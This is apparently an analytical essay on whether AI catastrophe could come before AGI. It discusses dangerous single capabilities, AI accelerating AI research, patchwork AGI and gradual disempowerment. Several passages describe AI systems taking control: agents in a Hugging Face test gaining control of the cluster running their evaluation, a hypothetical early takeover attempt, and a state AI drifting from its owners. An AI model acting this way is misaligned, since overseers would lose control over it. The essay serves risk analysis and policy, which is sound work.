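With half-linked abilities at 0.3, danger is about three times as likely as AGI, and with independent abilities it is about 100,000 times as likely. Planners should therefore pay little attention to the larger ratio and more to the result that danger is more likely than AGI in both cases.

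To put the example in terms of time, suppose the probability of each ability starts at zero and rises by 0.1 a year. If the abilities are independent, danger becomes more likely than not shortly after two years, and AGI only after more than nine. If they always arrive together, both reach even odds after five years. The seven-year gap in the independent case could be longer than many safeguards take to put in place.

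A ten-part definition of AGI is plausible, since *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests ten equally weighted domains and reserves the term for a score of 100%. A model that lacked one domain would fail, however good it was at hacking. A looser definition narrows the gap between the probability of danger and the probability of AGI. If AGI required at least six of the ten abilities, and a model had each one independently with probability 0.3, the probability of AGI would be about 0.05. With a probability of 0.8 for each ability, it would be about 0.97, almost the same as the probability of danger. People who define AGI strictly will therefore tend to see a long dangerous period before it, which may almost disappear under a looser definition.

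The example also assumes that one dangerous ability is enough. Someone who thinks a catastrophe also requires long-range planning from the AI would multiply by the probability of that ability. This lowers the probability of danger from 0.66 to about 0.20 at the lower setting and from 0.99 to about 0.79 at the higher one. In both cases, danger remains more likely than the strict form of AGI. If AGI requires every ability needed for danger, danger cannot come after AGI.

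The dispute therefore depends partly on how closely abilities advance together. The policy researcher Helen Toner infers from the unevenness of current models that different definitions of AGI are likely to be met at widely separated dates, which suggests that abilities are only loosely linked. Turchin has leaned the other way, writing in an earlier version of his paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, that many kinds of dangerous AI cluster around roughly human-level ability. He therefore proposed measuring the distance to danger by how much human work AI could do. That measure is close to AGI, even though his definition avoids the term. If the clustering is real, warnings based on his definition would usually come at about the same time as warnings based on AGI.

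### From an ability to a catastrophe

The main objection is that a dangerous ability is not enough to cause a catastrophe. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill and the intention to do enormous harm, and has to get past defenders. A model that answers expert questions about viruses supplies at most part of the skill.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states the objection more precisely using a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's ladder consists of expertise, money, equipment and access, and AI can add some missing rungs. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium, and it can write propaganda but can't provide an audience that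 trusts the source. On this account, an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm.

The evidence from biology is consistent with single capabilities becoming dangerous first. Non-experts with a model wrote better laboratory protocols than those with only the internet, but a trial with 153 participants found that access to a model had no significant effect on completing the laboratory work itself.

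AI can make an attack possible by helping with only the steps the attacker cannot manage alone. A novice may still be far from able to cause serious harm after getting help, but a state programme, a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider may need help with only a few steps. The people most worth watching may therefore be those who already have most of what they need, a smaller group than everyone with access to a chatbot. Hacking has fewer physical barriers than biology or nuclear weapons because the whole operation takes place on computers. CSIS thinks that AI can carry out most or all of the steps by itself in some domains.

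Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. Treatments take longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that defenders overlooked, and operators may leave software unpatched for years because a power grid cannot stop for maintenance or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

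This claim is more convincing for old infrastructure than for software in general. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, hold up better. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. The International AI Safety Report considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, according to Das. A government could give defenders an advantage through early access to strong models, but a patch helps only if the operator installs it.

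Intent is the hardest part to estimate. Turchin acknowledges that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. But he argues that if a powerful AI system is widely available, its many users will eventually try every possible use. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because only a few states have them.

Another invented calculation shows how much the number of users matters. Suppose that each person or group with access to a dangerous system has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is then about 1% with ten users and about 63% with 1,000. The real chance per user is unknown and surely varies widely, but the comparison explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to verify the identity of customers who use the most dangerous biological functions, and to protect their models from theft. They want these limits to provide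 time to build stronger defences, and do not expect them to last forever.

So the objection makes the calculation less alarming but does not show that claim (a) is true. Material controls, practical difficulty and good defences can keep a dangerous ability from causing a catastrophe, but none of them depends on whether the AI is general. A catastrophe before AGI is impossible only if these barriers hold, and someone has to maintain them.

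### Loss of control again

Transformer says that some risks, "such as loss of control, do rely on the existence of AGI". Of the claims set out earlier, it rejects (a) but accepts (b), that only loss of control requires AGI. A reader could agree with everything it says about biology and still think MIRI is right about when machines will become impossible to stop.

Others who stress single capabilities are less willing to concede this. Sotala describes several AI systems that each suspect a rival will soon become more capable. Such a system might act against people early, even with a slim chance of success, because its chances would be worse if it waited. A failed takeover could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The scenario shows that AI acting on its own may be able to cause a catastrophe without meeting MIRI's threshold, the ability to defeat humanity. It does not show that narrow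 AI could escape control, because Sotala has AGIs in mind.

Turchin adds a route to danger that does not require the AI to escape. A state could connect AI to its surveillance system, economic planning and nuclear forces. The AI would not need to gather resources or build weapons, because its owners would already have given it both. As they came to rely on it more, it could gradually stop doing what they wanted. He imagines an AI that is far above human level in some respects but still needs people's help with many tasks, so it might not qualify as AGI under a strict definition. How much it could do would depend heavily on what the government chose to connect it to.

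Hendrycks and colleagues see automated AI research as another way to lose control. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and Hendrycks and colleagues think running such a process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. The systems might well be general by the end of that year, but the first of them would need to be good only at AI research and might still be unable to do simple physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

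## How narrower systems could lead to general and dangerous ones

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. In his version, a general system starts the explosion. But the process depends on only one of the machine's skills, designing machines, so a narrower system with that skill might start it too. The explosion would then produce the first general system.

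AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement. The models that now help with their research are general-purpose, so they are not strictly narrow AI. But the process needs only a narrow set of their abilities, mainly writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.

AGI could also arrive without any single system becoming general. People could combine many specialised systems into a collection that can do things none of them can do alone.

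### How AI research feeds back into itself

A researcher has an idea for training models more efficiently, writes the code and tests it on a small model. If the test goes well, the company uses the idea in a large training run. The new model then helps researchers with the next round of ideas. If this help leads to the next model sooner, the process becomes a feedback loop.

AI does some of this work much better than the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify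 SWE tasks* predicts the strongest performance on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Deciding which idea deserves a month of computing power is a very different task.

Faster programming also leaves other delays in place. A team that codes ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Some experiments take weeks no matter how quickly the code is written, because a method may show its value only late in training. People also still supply much of the judgement. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that people at Google DeepMind remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong.

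These delays could limit the gains. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one reader considered researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If extra code can't substitute for that work, even instant coding would at most double their output. By the same arithmetic, coding ten times as fast would multiply it by only about 1.8.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. She treats a model's capability as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from software. If software used to account for half the progress, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times,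 partly because AI may not explain the whole speed-up.

Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a simple formula from economics:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing power)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers' labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares the increase to having researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

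Her formula assumes that more labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example through better-chosen experiments. If it can't, even a hundredfold gain in labour would achieve little.

### When progress accelerates

Even a large speed-up need not cause an explosion. Before AI contributed much, companies kept progress fairly steady by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, which roughly compensated for ideas becoming harder to find. A single jump in researchers' speed would bring them to the harder ideas sooner, and progress would then slow again. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must add more research capacity than the next improvement requires.

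An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes research 1.4 times as fast, and that the first doubling takes six months. The 1.4 is roughly what Cotra's formula gives if the doubling also doubles the available labour. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how much more work each one takes than the one before.

| Extra work for each new doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Total | Result |
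|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0, 5.1, 4.4, 3.8 | 19 | Progress accelerates |
| 40% | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 24 | AI only keeps pace |
| 60% | 6.0, 6.9, 7.8, 9.0 | 30 | Progress slows |

AI does much useful research in all three cases, and an observer who saw only the first six months could not tell them apart. So evidence that AI is speeding up research now does not show whether the process will run away.

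### Has AI already sped up research?

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company between August and October 2026. METR examined internal test results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

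Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to estimate how much of this was due to AI. They work with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure fits a calculation that splits the doubling into one factor for AI and another for everything else:

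2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.7 × 1.15 ≈ 2

Simply giving AI 80% of the extra speed would produce 1.8, so the choice of method matters little.

The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. The group had pushed its forecasts back in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), partly because it no longer expected AI to help as much before AI could do all the coding.

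But the figure of 1.7 is only as reliable as METR's two numbers. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Using 1.4 instead of 2 in the calculation above lowers AI's contribution to about 1.3.

Outsiders can't check the 80% either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes their work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

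Other explanations are possible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that Anthropic's public models were partly catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. Al-Sibai's *What Actually Happens When Programmers Use AI Is Hilarious* describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but there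 is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

More recent estimates still differ. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed a METR study in which programmers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and a survey of Anthropic staff in which the average answer was four times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

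Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The company based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much time AI saves, because a change that needs one small correction counts the same as one that needs extensive human work.

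Google's index of model quality, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The new rate is about 30% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

The company's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic. When Argon was released, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant help from AI that was too small to show up clearly in the data. Without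 new measurements, the October report is better evidence than these statements.

Naam thinks that work inside the companies contradicts the forecasts of an imminent explosion. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But those figures describe AI working alone, whereas most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, according to METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A researcher who gives an agent ten tasks and discards five failures can still get more done that day than without the agent.

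AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to roughly twofold. There is less evidence that it will keep growing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

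### The objection from bottlenecks

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the outside world limits the speed of innovation, because many useful skills require feedback from real use, and people and organisations change slowly. This suggests that automating one step of AI research will mostly move the delay to the next step.

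Something similar has happened in ordinary software companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found developers with AI wrote 30% more code but did not complete significantly more software. Colleagues had to review the extra code, and the average review time grew from about seven days to more than ten.

One reply is that AI companies can also automate reviewing. Another is that METR measured the quality of Anthropic's finished models, not just the volume of code. If AI caused most of the improvement, bottlenecks can't have absorbed all the gains. An AI company can also test a new model internally without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of AI's effects on society but wouldn't necessarily slow the research.

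This reply is weaker for open-ended work, because METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Automated research might widen that gap by producing AI that keeps getting better at programming but has the same poor judgement. To produce a general system, it would also have to find ways to train judgement, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether it can.

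### Specialised systems that add up to a general one

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these systems help build new ones when people need something that no existing system can do, so the set as a whole is general even though no single system is.

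Drexler thought this could be safer than a single agent. People could give each service a limited task and use some services to check others, and no service would need long-term goals of its own. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that competition favors agents, because an agent that acts by itself is faster than a tool that waits for human instructions. If he is right, companies will gradually remove the human decisions that make Drexler's arrangement safe.

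Turchin places "self-improving organizations", in which humans still play a part, between ordinary companies and self-improving AI. An AI company whose staff use its models to build better ones fits that description. On this view, asking whether a model can improve itself comes too late, because the company and its models may already be improving the technology together, even if the models can't do so unaided.

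*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extends the idea to agents that deal with one another directly. It suggests that general ability may first appear as "patchwork AGI", in a group of agents with complementary skills where no single agent is an AGI. One agent might plan a project, hire others to write the software and analyse the data, and pay a human to do any physical work. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets in which agents trade under audit.

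Connecting specialist systems does not automatically make the group general. If no member has a particular skill, the group lacks it too, unless it can buy or develop that skill. Errors also accumulate. If a project passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the project succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless other agents catch the mistakes.

If such a group did work, people would disagree about whether it was AGI. If it was, AGI could arrive without a launch or a single model to inspect. Otherwise, claim (a), that no AI catastrophe can happen before AGI, would be harder to defend, because the group might be as capable as the AGI people were waiting for.

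### Why the period before AGI could be decisive

Suppose AGI is six years away at the current pace of research and a safeguard takes four years to put in place. A government then has two years to decide whether to start. If AI doubles the pace of research today, AGI is only three years away, and the safeguard will be a year late even if the government starts immediately. The government can therefore miss its deadline while every existing system is still well short of AGI.

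AI might also shorten the lead times for safeguards. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. AI agents can help with that research, but they would do less to speed up safeguards that depend on legislation, international agreements or new factories.

Outsiders may also learn of the acceleration late. Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15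 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public therefore learned of a possible warning sign almost four months late. At double the old pace, that delay would cover nearly eight months' worth of progress.

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, and they want companies to monitor it in a standard way. Companies also have the most control over it while people still choose the experiments and approve most of the code, because managers can slow the research by telling their staff to stop. That gets harder as AI takes over those decisions, particularly if a company no longer has enough people who understand the work. Even someone who accepts claim (a) therefore has reason to act before AGI exists, since the best opportunity to slow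 its arrival may come while people still do part of the research.

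## The case that no single threshold matters

The arguments so far each tie the danger to a threshold, whether superintelligence, expert-level hacking or self-accelerating AI research. Two groups of writers think it is a mistake to look for one, for opposite reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to pass whatever level people call AGI without any sudden change in the world. Others fear that AI could ruin or sideline humanity through many small changes, with no single moment when things clearly went wrong.

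### AGI and the atomic bomb

In May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's new model o3 a kind of AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with the essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that even if a company had built AGI, by any definition, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans because of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project. An explosion proved that the bomb worked, and the bomb had immediate effects, helping to end a war and reordering world politics. They think no level of general ability has special significance, so there will be no comparable event to observe, and they expect AGI's effects to take decades to arrive.

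AGI would be hard to observe even if everyone agreed on a test. OpenAI's definition compares AI with people at economically valuable work, and performance at that work depends partly on the world the system operates in. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can determine. Benchmarks are easier to run, but developers can train models to do well on them without making the models useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. The September 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra is consistent with their conclusion.

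The contrast with the bomb is weaker for single capabilities. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and a successful attack has immediate effects. Advanced hacking resembles the bomb more than AGI does in both respects. The contrast is therefore a good argument against using AGI as the threshold, but it doesn't rule out thresholds for particular abilities.

A declaration of AGI might also matter even if the term is empty. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by expecting a technological threshold, whether or not the technology ever reaches it. A government that believes a rival is about to build AGI may act on that belief even if the term is poorly defined.

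### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because a technology changes an economy only after people have built products with it, adopted them and reorganised their work. In a July lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of electricity in factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric power source and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, so owners could lay out a factory around the assembly line. The change also required new ways of hiring and training, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects the same kind of reorganisation for AI to take decades, and says it has barely begun even in software.

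On this view, whichever of the United States and China puts AI to better use across its economy will gain more, and a lead of a few months in building models matters little.

This argument is strong for economic growth and jobs, which depend on millions of organisations changing how they work, but weak for misuse. A small group planning an attack doesn't have to retrain a workforce or need anyone else to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of the essay, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to adopt AI quickly.

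### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument about loss of control distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. They think a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two. It includes capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing good novels, alongside powers, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. A system has those powers only if people grant them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that there is no critical point at which control becomes impossible.

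The distinction is useful, like Aguirre's separation of autonomy from intelligence, but it assumes that power comes only from people. A capable enough system may be able to take some. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents under test ended up controlling the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) considers this close to the path of a real takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

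Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people designed the test environment badly and can design a better one. That is true, but how good the design has to be depends on the system inside it. A barrier that contains one model may fail against the next, and the level of capability at which it fails is a threshold, even if every barrier has a different one. The distinction between capability and power therefore suggests that control may have many critical points, which people can move by building better barriers, but it can't show that control never has one.

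### What changed by November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Most of this is consistent with the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. That essay already put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and it made resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the main defence against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clarified that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

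The larger change in Narayanan and Kapoor's position concerns AI that improves itself. In April 2025 they rejected scenarios of very fast progress and saw no need to plan for them. A month later they admitted they could be wrong and called for early-warning systems. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on the research agenda of their new non-profit, STABL. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

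They also now think existing institutions need serious reform, and they have become more critical of people who treat those institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

So they now treat one possible threshold other than AGI as important enough to watch for. They had pointed out in 2025 that either AGI or self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

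### Accumulative risk

The other group of writers also expects gradual change but finds it much less reassuring. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) observes that most writers on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers) imagine one abrupt event. She calls this "decisive" risk and distinguishes it from "accumulative" risk.

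| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local disruption |
| Spread | Reaches almost everything society depends on | Passes through particular areas, such as finance or the media |
| Growth | Each gain in power makes the next easier | Disruptions worsen one another and weaken society's ability to recover |
| End | Abrupt catastrophe | A further shock sets off a collapse |

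Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can break in through household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

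The trigger in this story, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, and Hendrycks and colleagues would count the ability to launch it as a critical capability. The scenario supports a more modest claim, that accumulated damage reduces the size of the shock a society can survive. This still matters when setting limits on dangerous capabilities, because a limit that is safe today could become too lenient if institutions weaken.

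Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent.

### Gradual disempowerment

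*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could happen without any collapse, and even during a boom. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because of something less visible, their need for people to function. For more than a century, around 60% of US output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order.

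If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, the need for human workers disappears. Most income would no longer go to workers, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. The state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on the public. AI could also run much of the police and the army, leaving far fewer people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

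These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government uses AI profits to support unemployed citizens, they come to rely on it for income, and it no longer needs them for tax revenue.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

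It is less clear that this could happen before AGI. The argument requires AI to outcompete people in almost every role in society, and a system or group of systems that could do so would meet many definitions of AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that risks of this kind could materialise long after AGI arrives. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI after its development and dies out as a result. Someone could accept all this and still hold claim (a), that no AI catastrophe can happen before AGI. Claim (c), that there is no need to prepare until AGI is close, is much harder to defend, because people may start losing influence when AI takes over the first important roles. Kasirzadeh challenges (a) more directly, since her scenario depends on many separate AI systems,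 none of which needs to be general.

### Whether people would keep the power to choose

Narayanan and Kapoor answer such fears mainly by arguing that people decide how much power AI gets. They think companies have strong business reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. Kulveit and colleagues, like Branwen, expect competition to push companies toward less oversight.

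Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies run mostly by AI start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while companies that keep people in charge grow by 5%. The AI-run companies will have half the market after about 16 years and 90% after about 33. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about oversight, and the share never moves by more than 3.4 percentage points in a year. If the growth rates are swapped, the AI-run companies' share slowly shrinks toward zero.

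So the disagreement is largely about whether companies that keep human checks on AI grow faster than companies that don't, and the answer could change. While AI makes expensive mistakes, the checks pay for themselves. As mistakes become rarer, the checks catch fewer of them but cost just as much. A law that requires oversight can remove the advantage of going without it, but only where the law applies, and countries also compete with each other.

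Governments may also demand fewer limits on how AI is used. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* recounts that in early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Developers can still refuse such demands, but the case shows that they can be penalized for it, and both sides will find it harder to stop working together once AI is part of most products and services.

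The distinction between capability and power still describes how AI comes to have influence. It doesn't show that humanity will keep control, because thousands of companies and governments decide separately how much power to give AI, and none of them decides the total. Kapoor seems to accept that good incentives may not be enough. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) want to prevent AI from autonomously controlling critical systems.

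### Whether anyone could reverse it

Jedlička mainly objects that almost nobody fights back in either gradual account. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe feedback that makes things worse but little that would slow the process. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines two decades later. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

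This makes a steady loss of human power less likely, but resistance works only while people can withhold something others need, as strikers withhold their labor. The Luddites had little lasting effect even though the factories still needed workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, each job that AI takes over weakens the next protest, so people would have to resist early, when the harm is still small and many of them are benefiting.

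Differences between countries offer another way to reverse disempowerment. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. A country that kept people in important roles could show others how to return people to those roles. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind economically, so the most powerful countries would be those where the public has the least influence.

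Some arrangements also become hard to undo even when no one defends them by force. Jedlička gives the example of a railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which persists because everyone has built trains and tracks to fit it. Yet the United States replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges with a standard one. People can change entrenched technology if they have the authority and the money, and gradual disempowerment would take both away from the public.

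The point of no return would be hard to notice because the usual statistics might look excellent. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. But neither paper identifies a level at which the process becomes irreversible, and both leave the warning signs to future research. A government could therefore collect all these figures and still not know which one should alarm it. If it waited for wages to fall, workers would already have lost much of their power to make it act.

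## Do abilities arrive together and suddenly, or unevenly and gradually?

People who treat AGI as the warning sign usually assume that the dangerous abilities will arrive along with all the others, while people who expect to watch the danger build up assume that no important ability will arrive suddenly. These assumptions are separate. AI could improve at everything together, but so slowly that societies have decades to adjust. It could also improve suddenly in hacking one year and in biology five years later.

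### Whether abilities rise together

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, much as they do when people take a range of intelligence tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among roughly 100 public models. The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this index to IQ.

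The correlation is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer AI models have more computing power and better training behind them, which improves almost everything at once. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. The tests also limit the evidence because, as Lewis points out, people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a skill that no model has yet will rarely show up in the data.

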